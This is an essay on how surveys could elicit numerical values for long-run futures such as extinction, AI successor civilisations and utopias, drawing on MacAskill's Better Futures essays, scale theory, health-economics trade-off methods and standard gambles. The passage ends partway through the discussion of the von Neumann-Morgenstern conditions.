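# Asking experts and the public to put numbers on the value of long-run futures

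## Value, probability and kinds of scale

Researchers can ask people to put a number on how good or bad the long-run future could be. Suppose they set human extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could realistically reach at 100, then ask respondents to rate a peaceful civilisation of AIs with no humans in it. One respondent answers 2 because she thinks a world without people is barely better than an empty one. Another answers 70 because he cares that somebody is living well and has no strong view on whether they should be human.

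Elicitation is a structured way of getting such a judgement from a person. Here the respondent judges a whole future, meaning everything that happens from now on in one possible course of history. Two futures have fixed numbers and form the endpoints of the scale, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at the top. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) defines the best feasible future as what we would get if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. Extinction, in the same essays, means that no humans remain and no morally valuable successor replaces them. A successor is a kind of being, AI or altered human, that takes humanity's place in running the future. A respondent who thinks AIs have no moral worth should therefore give 0 to a future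 in which only AIs remain, since on her view it meets the definition of extinction.

The answer matters to anyone deciding how much to give up to keep humans in charge. If the answer is 2, replacement by AIs is nearly as great a loss as extinction and deserves nearly as much effort to prevent. If it is 70, most of what humanity could hope for would survive the replacement, and a pandemic that killed everyone and left no successors would be far worse. The answer also affects what goals people should give an AI.

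### How likely, how good, and what to do

Most surveys about the long-run future have not asked for values of this kind, and many ask for probabilities instead. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a post introducing his essays, MacAskill (2025) lists three well-known estimates: about 4% for human extinction from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), and 16% from the philosopher Toby Ord for all existential catastrophes this century, which include more than extinction. These figures don't measure how bad any of the catastrophes would be. Two forecasters may agree on 4% even if one regards extinction as the loss of nearly everything and the other regards it as a sad end to a species that was doing little good.

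Other surveys ask what people should do. In March 2025 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, held an *Existential Choices Debate Week*. The claim under debate was that, at the margin, work on reducing the chance of our extinction is better than work on improving the futures in which we survive. According to the forum's announcement, users could place themselves on a banner between "strong disagree" and "strong agree". Someone might vote "strong agree" because they think surviving futures will be very good anyway, or because they expect those futures to be poor but see no way to improve them. Some voters may have had the second reason, since a contributor to the debate week observed that people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better.

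Suppose each possible future i has a probability pᵢ and a value vᵢ. The expected value of the future is the sum of pᵢ·vᵢ over all the possibilities, and an action that shifts each probability by Δpᵢ is worth the sum of Δpᵢ·vᵢ. In a forecasting survey, respondents estimate the pᵢ. In a survey about priorities, they judge the whole second sum, including their guesses at the shifts, so their answers can't be used to work out any single vᵢ. Value elicitation is meant to measure only the vᵢ. Respondents therefore have to suppose that the future in question happens, however unlikely they think it is, and this is harder than it sounds. Someone who gives the peaceful AI civilisation a low number because he doubts that AIs would stay peaceful is judging its probability instead of its value.

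Even a complete set of probabilities and values may not settle what to do. MacAskill's essays are about which outcomes are good, and he does not hold that people should always maximise the good, whatever the sacrifice or the means. A respondent can value the AI civilisation at 70 and still refuse to help bring it about, because she has obligations to people alive now.

### Three kinds of scale

A number on a questionnaire can carry more or less information, depending on how it was produced. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales according to which transformations preserve the information in their numbers. His classification is still the usual starting point.

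An ordinal scale records only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 for the softest minerals to 10 for the hardest. The scale is based on a scratch test, described in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, in which the harder mineral scratches the softer. The test doesn't establish that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 8 to 9, so any renumbering that preserves the order would work just as well.

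A ranking of futures has the same weakness when a decision involves risk. Suppose three futures are ranked from worst to best as extinction, the AI civilisation, and a common-sense utopia, meaning a rich, free, peaceful and happy society much like the ideal most people picture. Policy A leads to the AI civilisation for certain, while Policy B leads to extinction or the utopia with equal chances. If the futures are valued at 0, 1 and 2, the policies tie. If the utopia is valued at 10 instead, B has the higher average, 5 against 1. If it is valued at 1.5, A has the higher average. All three sets of values fit the same ranking, so the ranking alone can't show which policy is better.

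On an interval scale, equal differences between the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, the standard example, the step from 10° to 20° is the same size as the step from 20° to 30°. The two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. But 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C, because the zero point is set by convention. Fahrenheit has a different zero, so the same two temperatures are 68° and 50°, which is a different ratio.

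A ratio scale has a non-arbitrary zero, and only its unit can be changed. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, so a temperature of 200 is twice a temperature of 100. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, meaning that the sizes of differences on them can be compared.

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of futures as cardinal, on an interval scale. If v is an acceptable set of values, so is

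v′ = a·v + b, with a greater than 0.

Here a changes the unit and b moves the zero. Suppose a respondent gives the values in the middle column below, and a second researcher prefers a scale whose zero is a dystopia as far below extinction as the best feasible future is above it. Setting a = 0.5 and b = 50 converts the respondent's values to the second researcher's scale.

| Future | Original value | Rescaled value |
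|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 50 |
| AI civilisation | 30 | 65 |
| Common-sense utopia | 60 | 80 |
| Best feasible future | 100 | 100 |

The utopia looks twice as good as the AI civilisation on the original scale but only 1.23 times as good on the new one, though the respondent has not changed her mind about anything. The ratios between gaps stay the same. In both columns, the gap between the utopia and the best feasible future is four thirds of the gap between the AI civilisation and the utopia (40 to 30, then 20 to 15). Because the probabilities of all possible futures add up to 1, the expected value of any policy on the new scale is a times its old expected value, plus b, so the policy that came out ahead before still does.

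"Twice as good" has a meaning once everyone agrees on the zero. If extinction is 0, it means that one future is twice as far above extinction as another, which is still a comparison of gaps. Fixing a second point also fixes the unit. Suppose two scales are related by y = ax + b. If extinction is 0 on both, b must be 0, and if the best feasible future is also 100 on both, a must be 1. A questionnaire therefore needs two endpoints, and a careless choice of them can cause errors that later arithmetic can't correct.

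Printing the numbers 0 to 100 beside a question does not by itself create an interval scale. Respondents may use the numbers as ranks, or squeeze everything they like into the top fifth. Stevens thought that most scales psychologists used were really ordinal. He warned that averages taken over them are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, although he granted that researchers often got useful results from such averages. He was writing after a committee of 19 British scientists had spent years failing to agree on whether a sensation such as loudness can be measured. One member held that talk of quantities of sensation was meaningless until somebody explained what adding two sensations would mean. Stevens replied that measurement does not require addition, provided there is some procedure for telling when two intervals are equal. Two futures cannot be added together the way two lengths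 can, so MacAskill and Moorhouse use such a procedure, comparing gambles to tell when two intervals of value are equal.

### What the numbers decide

MacAskill's argument shows why a ranking is not enough, despite the trouble the numbers cause. He splits the expected value of the future into two factors. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a future of roughly zero value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a future, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Multiplying S by F gives roughly the expected value of the future on the same scale.

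He supposes, for illustration, that S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value of the future is 8% of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise S to 100% and the expected value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

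The general formula is short. Perfecting survival gains F·(1 − S) and perfecting the surviving futures gains S·(1 − F), so the ratio of the second gain to the first is

[S / (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) / F].

If F is read as a probability, this is the odds of surviving multiplied by the odds against a best feasible future. The table gives the inputs MacAskill and Trammell consider.

| Chance of surviving (S) | Value given survival (F) | The two odds | Ratio of gains |
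|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.86 × 1 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 4 × 9 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 × 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 × 99 | 9,801 |

Both inputs change from row to row, and the rise from 36 to 9,801 comes more from the higher chance of survival than from the lower value. But changing the value alone can reverse the conclusion. If survival is held at 80%, the ratio is 396 with F at 1% and 4 with F at 50%. With F at 90% it drops below a half, so preventing catastrophe becomes the larger problem. The two problems are equal in size exactly when F equals S. As MacAskill acknowledges, the argument therefore also fails for someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain. With F at 10%, for example, it fails once the chance of survival is under 10%. Forecasters have worked on S, but hardly anyone has tried to measure the values that go into F.

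F is an average over the futures that might follow survival, so it depends on both their probabilities and their values, including the respondent's answer to the question about the AI civilisation. Suppose, with invented figures, that survival has a 40% chance of leading to the AI civilisation and otherwise leads to a human future worth 10. F is then 34% for the respondent who wrote 70 and 6.8% for the one who wrote 2. With survival still at 80%, their ratios are about 8 and 55.

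If she had written 0, the AI civilisation would move out of F and into the risk of catastrophe, because MacAskill and Trammell count any outcome within a tenth of a percentage point of zero as a failure to survive. Survival would fall to 48%, F would go back up to 10%, and the ratio would be about 8 again. A small change in one valuation would therefore change which futures count as survival. They concede that their dividing line can give unintuitive results for AI takeovers, and the example suggests that a forecast of survival is of little use here until someone has decided which futures are worth nothing.

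Multiplying two averages can mislead in another way. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are 10% and 20%, as before. But if somebody averts a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future saved is worth on average only 1.9% of the best. Removing all the risk would therefore gain less than 0.4 percentage points, not the 2 points found by multiplying the averages.

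The calculation also assumes that surviving futures are good on the whole. Readers who replied to MacAskill's post questioned this, pointing to the suffering of wild animals and of digital minds that people might create to use. If F were negative, survival would be a loss. The ratio of 36 also compares only how much is at stake in each problem, leaving out how much anyone can do about it. MacAskill regards doubts about how much can be done as the strongest objection to his view, and because of them he places work on better futures in the same range of priority as work on survival rather than a higher one.

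Some moral views reject any attempt to put numbers on the value of futures. Some do so because they hold that certain futures are neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as each other, and others because they don't use the idea of a good outcome at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave such views out of their calculations, and they call the assumption that any two prospects are comparable "very substantive".

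## Fixing the zero, the top and the bottom of the scale

A respondent can place a future between two endpoints only if she knows which futures the endpoints are. "Extinction" and "the best feasible future" each cover many possible histories, and two people who picture different ones can give very different numbers to a future they agree about. The bottom of the scale is even harder to fix, because some futures are worse than extinction and it isn't obvious how much worse they can get.

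### Which extinction counts as zero

The zero is only a point to measure from, so giving extinction the number 0 doesn't imply that it is harmless. But everyone has to measure from the same point, and the definition that MacAskill and Moorhouse use allows several. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, their summary of the argument for an online forum, objected that a future in which the human population falls to zero violently and painfully is worse than nothing, while one in which it falls to zero over a million pleasant years is good. The reader assumed they meant something like everyone painlessly ceasing to exist tomorrow. The reply was that the objection was fair, that they should at least have written "near-term extinction", and that an outcome worth exactly 0 would need a very specific description. The summary defines amounts of value by comparison with extinction "in a few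 hundred years", which leaves time for about ten more generations.

For some respondents these differences are trivial. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the number of good lives is comparing eight billion deaths with a civilisation that might fill galaxies, so a painful extinction and a painless one both round to 0. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now may base most of her judgement on how they die. She would also rate a few hundred more years of ordinary life as clearly better than extinction next year, because her grandchildren would benefit greatly.

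A whole future also includes whatever happens after the last human dies. Wild animals would go on living, and MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the possibility that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if we did not. One respondent may picture an empty galaxy after human extinction, and another a galaxy full of aliens. Both score extinction as 0 because the instructions require it, so they measure all their other numbers from different baselines.

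Under their definition, humanity also doesn't count as extinct if it has a morally valuable successor. This is reasonable in a philosophical argument but awkward in a questionnaire, because the researcher can't tell which futures are at 0 until the respondent has said which successors she values.

Describing the endpoint by what happens in it would be simpler. For example, next year every human dies painlessly, no AI or other intelligent being made by humans survives, and no aliens ever arrive. Respondents can then rate the AI civilisation like any other item. Those who see no worth in AIs can put it at 0, and those who think the AIs would suffer can put it lower.

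### Two candidates for 100

One advantage of common-sense utopia is that people can picture it. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's description, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time, and they can choose to live on Earth or beyond it. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

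Nobody can clearly picture the best feasible future, and MacAskill thinks we should assume we have almost no idea what it would look like. He and Moorhouse set the top of the scale at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over outcomes. They don't use the respondent's own distribution, because then she could never discover that she had been wrong about how good the top is. They also keep the top fixed as prospects improve, because otherwise a policy that made every outcome better would raise the top too. But this means respondents must compare a future with something only a much better-informed observer could identify. Each moral view also has its own best feasible future. One respondent's 100 might be a universe full of blissful minds with no friendships or knowledge, which another respondent would count as the loss of almost everything.

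The scale has two named thresholds below the top. A future worth at least 90% as much as the best feasible one is "near-best", or a "eutopia", and one worth at least 50% as much is "mostly great". Value doesn't jump at either threshold, so a rise from 10% to 20% is worth as much as a rise from 45% to 55%, even though the second crosses the "mostly great" threshold.

A respondent's score for a future can change greatly depending on whether common-sense utopia or the best feasible future is set at 100, even if her opinion stays the same. Suppose that, with extinction at zero, she thinks a certain civilisation of peaceful, contented AIs is nine tenths as good as common-sense utopia. She also thinks the best feasible future is 900 times as good as common-sense utopia, since it might fill a great many galaxies. If the researchers set common-sense utopia at 100, she gives the AI civilisation 90.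 If they set the best feasible future at 100 instead, common-sense utopia falls to 100/900, or about 0.11, and the AI civilisation falls to 90/900, or 0.1.

If the best feasible future is R times as good as common-sense utopia, dividing a rating on the first scale by R gives the rating on the second. To illustrate how far moral views can differ, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that common-sense utopia is worth 80% of the best feasible future on some views and 0.01% on others. These figures give the first and last rows below. Everyone in the table would give the AI civilisation 90 on the first scale.

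| Best feasible future compared with common-sense utopia (R) | Common-sense utopia, with the best feasible future at 100 | AI civilisation on the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as good | 80 | 72 |
| 900 times as good | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 times as good | 0.01 | 0.009 |

A slider that accepts only whole numbers would record the last two respondents' answers as 0, the same as extinction. Leaving the top undefined is worse. If a questionnaire describes 100 only as "the best possible future", one respondent may think of a happy Earth and another of a settled universe. They could hold the same opinion of the AI civilisation but answer 90 and 0.1 respectively, giving an average of about 45 that reflects neither respondent's view.

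Even the 99.99th percentile may be too low for the 100 mark. Another reader of the summary asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. On an extreme enough view, most of the expected value lies there, so the future marked 100 is far below the best ones.

### Why most moral views are fussy about the top

Whether common-sense utopia belongs at 80 or at 0.01 depends largely on how value grows as a civilisation gets bigger. A moral view is bounded if no possible world can exceed some fixed amount of positive value, and unbounded otherwise. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is unbounded, because more happy people always make the world better. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view "fussy" if, on that view, few futures come close to the best feasible one, and "easygoing" if many do. Their test assumes that humanity survives but that nobody tries harder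 than people do today to bring about the best outcome. If mostly-great futures are then very unlikely, say under 1%, the view is fussy. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy, although they grant that this isn't intuitively obvious.

Part of their case, which doesn't depend on size, is that a future might be rich and free and still lose most of its value through one mistake, such as treating digital minds as property, or filling the world with people who live well but think and behave identically. They model this by making the value of the future a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. Six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, about 7% of the 0.48 or so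 at the 99.9th percentile. The result depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, as it can when the factors are added, a single low score lowers the total value much less.

Size matters most on unbounded views. The simplest of these are linear, so twice the resources can produce twice the value. Humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. The resources would also have to go to the right things. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the best uses of matter and energy to yield far more value than nearly all other uses, just as a few books outsell most of the rest. On a linear view, then, a mostly-great future has to use most of the reachable universe for something close to the best purpose.

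A ceiling on the value of the whole universe has little effect in practice, even though it would seem to solve this problem by letting a modest civilisation get near the ceiling. The universe is vast and probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so the total value still rises roughly linearly with what humanity adds.

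The ceiling has to apply instead to the difference that humanity makes. Here much depends on whether good and bad things go into the calculation separately or together. As an illustration, let one unit be the amount of good in a common-sense utopia around one star, and let x units have the value

f(x) = x / (1 + x), with f(−x) = −f(x).

The ceiling is 1, and common-sense utopia reaches 0.5, just enough to count as mostly great. Suppose a civilisation fills the 10²² stars within reach, and all of them are wonderful except one, which holds one unit of misery. If goods and bads count separately, the goods come to almost exactly 1 and the misery to −0.5. The total is slightly less than 0.5, so a single bad star keeps the future from being mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach the same figure in their argument, and the result is worse if suffering counts for more than happiness.

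Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the function gives the same civilisation a score of almost 1. This kind of view is easygoing, but it has a strange consequence called "scale tipping". If a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by other galaxies of happiness, the total is 0. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises the total to 0.5, so a change too small to notice moves the future from equal in value to extinction to mostly great.

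A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested avoiding this by multiplying people's average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. One more happy star would then barely change either figure. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a view of this sort and that it does avoid scale tipping. But he objected that it must apply only to the difference humanity makes, or it becomes linear in practice, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look very good in expectation. Views with a ceiling but no floor tend towards that conclusion because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

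All of this concerns which views survive scrutiny, whereas a survey measures the views people have, which may be very different. In the summary, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. They report that intuition strongly favours the utopia, which puts it well above 10 on the scale, but they think the intuition is mistaken. Respondents who answer from intuition will therefore look easygoing, while those with a worked-out theory of population ethics may give the same utopia a number thousands of times smaller.

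Common-sense utopia is the safer choice for 100 in most questionnaires, provided respondents may also give answers above 100. Respondents can imagine it, and their ratings of ordinary futures don't all end up near 0. Researchers can ask separately how many times better than this the best feasible future would be, which gives the R needed to convert the ratings. The fussiest respondents will give enormous numbers, but it is better to see those numbers than to hide them by setting 100 at the best feasible future.

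### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures are worse than no future, such as a lasting dystopia where most people or digital minds might live in misery they can't escape. Many respondents will want to place such a future below 0. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that any meaningful lower limit exists, because any dystopia could be much larger or involve worse suffering. To illustrate different moral views, they place the worst feasible future as far below extinction as the best is above it on some views, and 10,000 times as far below on another.

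Health economists have dealt with a smaller version of this problem for decades. They value states of health on a scale with death at 0 and full health at 1, often with a method called time trade-off. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* applies this method to health states described by a standard questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. A respondent first decides whether a state is better or worse than being dead. If it is better, she chooses between ten years in that state and x years in full health. The interviewer changes x until she has no preference, and the value of the state is x/10. For example, someone with no preference between six years in full health and ten years with severe back pain values living with that pain at 0.6.

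This question can't produce a negative answer, because nobody can live a negative number of years, as researchers point out in *Time trade-off*, a review of the method's variants. For a state worse than death the Canadian interviewers therefore offered a different choice. The respondent could die immediately, or spend 10 − x years in the bad state followed by x years in full health. If h is the value of the bad state, the second option is worth (10 − x)·h + x. When it is exactly as good as death, this sum is 0, so

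h = −x / (10 − x).

A respondent who needs five healthy years to make up for five bad ones values the bad state at −1. One who needs eight healthy years to make up for two bad ones values it at −4. The interviewers worked in steps of three months, so the most extreme possible answer was 9.75 healthy years for three months in the bad state, a value of −39. The older version of the method produced values as low as −39 in Poland too.

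The −39 depends partly on the step size, and with steps of one month the lowest value would have been −119. Near the bottom, small changes in an answer also have large effects. A respondent who moves from 9.5 healthy years to 9.75 lowers the value from −19 to −39. Extreme answers can dominate an average. If nine people value a state at 0.5 and a tenth values it at −39, the mean is −3.45, although nine out of ten think the state is better than death.

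Researchers have dealt with this mainly by compressing the negative numbers. The Canadian team followed most earlier studies and replaced each negative value v with v/(1 − v), which can't fall below −1. *Population preference values for health states*, a British study of leukaemia, instead changed every value below −1 to −1. The two methods produce different results from the same answers.

| Healthy years needed (x) | Raw value | Rescaled by v/(1 − v) | Cut off at −1 |
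|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 | −4 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 |

The defence of these adjustments is practical. *The QALY is ableist*, a critique of the quality-adjusted life years that economists calculate from such values, explains that negative values have no lower limit in theory and that very low ones can greatly affect the average. But it also calls the limit of −1 rather arbitrary. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, a reanalysis of the Polish data, likewise criticises the rescaling as arbitrary and treats the resulting negative values as dubious.

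The algebra supports the critics. Rescaling turns −x/(10 − x) into −x/10, which divides by the full ten years instead of by the time spent in the bad state. The new number no longer describes the respondent's choice. She thought two bad years followed by eight healthy ones were no better than death, but with the bad state at −0.8, those ten years are worth 6.4 healthy years, which is much better than death. Rescaling also changes the relative sizes of the gaps between values, which an interval scale is supposed to preserve. *Valuing health states* applied the formula to a method that builds an interval scale from verbal judgements, to compare its scores with time trade-off scores. It warned that users of that method don't normally make this adjustment.

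Another solution, which economists call lead-time trade-off, is to build the limit into the question. Suppose a respondent is offered ten healthy years followed by ten years in a bad state, and says that five healthy years followed by death would be just as good. Then 5 = 10 + 10h, and h is −0.5. If she would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad ones, h is −1, the lowest value the question can record. According to *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, people found such questions difficult, and their answers were inconsistent and depended heavily on how the task was framed. Researchers responded with a composite method, which uses the simple question for states better than death and adds the healthy years only for the rest.

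A researcher could ask about dystopias in much the same way, using utopian centuries in place of healthy years. If a respondent judges one century of the dystopia followed by nine centuries of common-sense utopia to be exactly as good as extinction now, then for that respondent a century of the dystopia is nine times as bad as a century of the utopia is good. The question can also be asked as a gamble, with probabilities of the two futures in place of numbers of centuries. Some respondents will say that no amount of utopia could make up for a century of the dystopia, and for them the formula gives no finite number.

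The reasons for imposing a floor are weaker here than in health. A value of −39 for a spell of illness may well come from a coarse questionnaire, but a respondent who gives a dystopia −10,000 may be expressing a moral view they hold on reflection. MacAskill estimates that suffering should get around four to ten times as much weight as happiness. A dystopia with as much suffering as the best feasible future has happiness would then score between −400 and −1,000, and a floor at −100 would remove most of what he wanted to express.

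MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two options that show how much a floor on the scale can hide. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table gives each option's expected value if the eutopia is the best feasible future, scored at 100, and the dystopia is the worst.

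| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.01 | −100 | 5 | 60 |
| Bounded above and below | 80 | −100 | 77 | 60 |
| Bounded above only | 80 | −1,000,000 | 77 | −99,930 |

The better option differs between the first two rows because the top of the scale is set differently. The last two rows differ only in the bottom of the scale. If a researcher applied the health economists' rescaling to the last row, the dystopia would rise from −1,000,000 to about −100 and the ambitious option from −99,930 to 60. A respondent who thought the ambitious option far worse than extinction would then appear to find it nearly as attractive as the safe option. Researchers who rescale answers about dystopias should therefore publish the raw numbers as well.

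### How much loss makes a catastrophe

Surveys that ask for the probability of a loss of value also depend on a scale of value. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, sent two questions to people working on long-term AI risk. As he describes in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, he asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In one question the cause was too little technical safety research, and in the other it was AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended. To give a probability, each respondent first had to decide how much loss is drastic.

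One reader thought a future 99.9% as good as it could have been would still be quite good, and asked whether the loss was meant to be relative or absolute. In absolute terms, losing even 0.1% of a cosmic civilisation would be an immense loss. Bensinger replied, in the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results* on the EA Forum, that he had meant a large relative change and that no respondent had expressed confusion, but one of the survey comments he published called the phrase confusing. That respondent said it could cover both a great future that might have been much greater and the destruction of the world. They answered 20% to both questions as a compromise, and added that the number would be higher on the first reading and lower on the second.

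People who agreed that an existential catastrophe is a relative loss still disagreed about how large the loss must be. Bensinger thought that losing one galaxy would not qualify but that losing 10% of the reachable galaxies clearly would. Others in the discussion took the term to mean losing most of the value, perhaps 90% of it, and pointed to Toby Ord, who writes that in an existential catastrophe very little of our potential remains. Bensinger found it odd to exclude a 40% loss. He said he more often needed to distinguish 40% losses from 0.4% losses than 90% losses from 40% losses. He had left the threshold vague partly because he expected a failure with AI to destroy nearly everything, so the exact figure would hardly matter.

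The threshold matters a great deal to someone who expects smaller losses. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI destroys all the value of the future, a 30% chance that it destroys a fifth, and a 50% chance that it destroys none. Her answer is 50% if losing a tenth of the value is enough to count, but 20% if most of it must be lost. The reader who raised the problem suggested stating a percentage in the question, or asking what fraction of the future's value people expected to be lost. The second version needs no threshold, and this researcher would answer 26%. Bensinger agreed that he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again.

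The words "than it could have been" also need an endpoint. For the question about research, Bensinger told respondents to imagine an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort on safety, such as ten thousand well-coordinated researchers working for 200 subjective years before advanced AI arrived. He told them not to use a world where God handed down a perfect program. The future of the high-effort world is a third candidate for the top of the scale, and it may be well below the best feasible future. He gave no such comparison for the second question, and one respondent asked which worlds he was comparing.

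In a parallel survey, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked instead about an "existential catastrophe", meaning that intelligent life from Earth dies out too early, or that its potential for a desirable future is drastically and permanently destroyed. A takeover by AIs would not be extinction under this definition, since the AIs would be intelligent life from Earth, but it could still count as destroyed potential. One of the organisers suspected that some respondents had read the term as human extinction, and thought that Bensinger's wording sounded more likely, although it was meant to cover basically the same outcomes. It is therefore unsafe to compare the two surveys' results as if respondents had been asked about the same event.

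Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Bensinger worked, did choose a number, for a market he set up on the prediction site Manifold. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, people bet on what the reason will be if advanced AI turns out well. An outcome is "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the maximum attainable value and existing humans don't suffer death or some other awful fate. The maximum, 100 on the scale, is what would result from correctly carrying out coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. The condition about existing humans is separate from the scale, so a future worth 90% of the maximum still fails if everyone alive today dies on the way to it.

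When asked why 20% was okay and 0.00002% was not, Yudkowsky said the 20% figure was arbitrary and personal, roughly the level he would gladly accept given how bad the prospects looked. Critics thought it far too demanding. One objected that a perfected human civilisation spanning hundreds of galaxies would count as a loss. It would if value rises linearly with the number of galaxies, because 20% of 20 billion galaxies is 4 billion.

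Another commenter questioned the linear view itself. He wrote that the difference between extinction and getting a millionth of the reachable cosmos felt bigger to him than the difference between a millionth and a fifth. A millionth would be about 20,000 galaxies. On a linear view, the second difference is about 200,000 times the first. His feeling is consistent only if a millionth of the cosmos is worth more than half as much as a fifth of it. If he valued a fifth at 60 on a scale with the whole at 100, he would have to value a millionth at more than 30, which would pass Yudkowsky's test provided existing humans came to no harm. A linear trader who expected the same future would give it 0.0001 and count it as a failure.

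## Asking through gambles

In a standard gamble, respondents compare getting a future for certain with a gamble between a better future and a worse one. The chance of the better future at which they judge the two options equally good gives a numerical value for the certain one. Saying that one difference between futures feels bigger than another only ranks the differences.

Set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and let F be the peaceful AI civilisation. An interviewer describes two prospects. In the first, F happens for certain. In the second, the best feasible future happens with probability p, and otherwise humanity goes extinct. If the respondent thinks the gamble is better when p is 50%, the interviewer lowers p. If she thinks F is better when p is 20%, the interviewer raises it again. Suppose she ends up judging the two prospects equally good at 30%. The gamble is worth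 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so F is worth 0.3 as well, or 30 on a scale that runs to 100. In general,

v(F) = p.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give this procedure in a footnote to their argument about how hard it is to reach a very good future. The procedure also provides a quick test for their "mostly great" threshold, which a future falls short of if it is worse than a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

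For a future D that is worse than extinction, the certain prospect has to be extinction. The interviewer looks for the probability q of the best feasible future, with D otherwise, that makes the gamble exactly as good as extinction. Then q × 1 + (1 − q) × v(D) = 0, which gives

v(D) = −q / (1 − q).

| Chance of the best future (q) | Chance of D | Value of D |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −1 |
| 90% | 10% | −9 |
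| 99% | 1% | −99 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | −999 |

This is the health economists' formula for states worse than death, with q in place of the share of healthy years. The lowest value it can give now depends on how finely the respondent can distinguish probabilities.

Interviewers can also use the gamble to value futures above the top of the scale. If common-sense utopia is set at 1, they can ask what chance r of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The best feasible future is then worth 1/r, which is the conversion ratio R.

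### The four conditions

The arithmetic assumes that a gamble is worth its expected value. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that someone's comparisons of prospects can be described this way if and only if they meet four conditions. A reasonable person can object to at least three of these conditions.

Completeness means that for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Some people can't say whether a small wise civilisation is better than a huge cheerful one, and they still can't say after the interviewer adds a few more happy people to the second. If the two had been equally good, the addition should have made the second better. In a standard gamble, such a respondent might find F clearly better than the gamble when p is below 20% and clearly worse when p is above 60%, but be unable to say which is better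 in between. An accurate record of her answer would include the whole range from 0.2 to 0.6. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the philosopher Erik Carlson's result that some incomplete views are compatible with measurement on a ratio scale.

Transitivity is the least controversial condition. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Continuity rules out infinite differences in value. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. A respondent rejects this if she thinks no chance of utopia below 100% could justify the risk of a lasting dystopia. The usual reply is that people accept a tiny risk of something terrible for a small benefit whenever they drive to a restaurant. She can answer that a car crash is far less bad than a galaxy full of misery. An interviewer should at least ask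 her about a risk of one in a trillion before recording that she would accept no risk at all.

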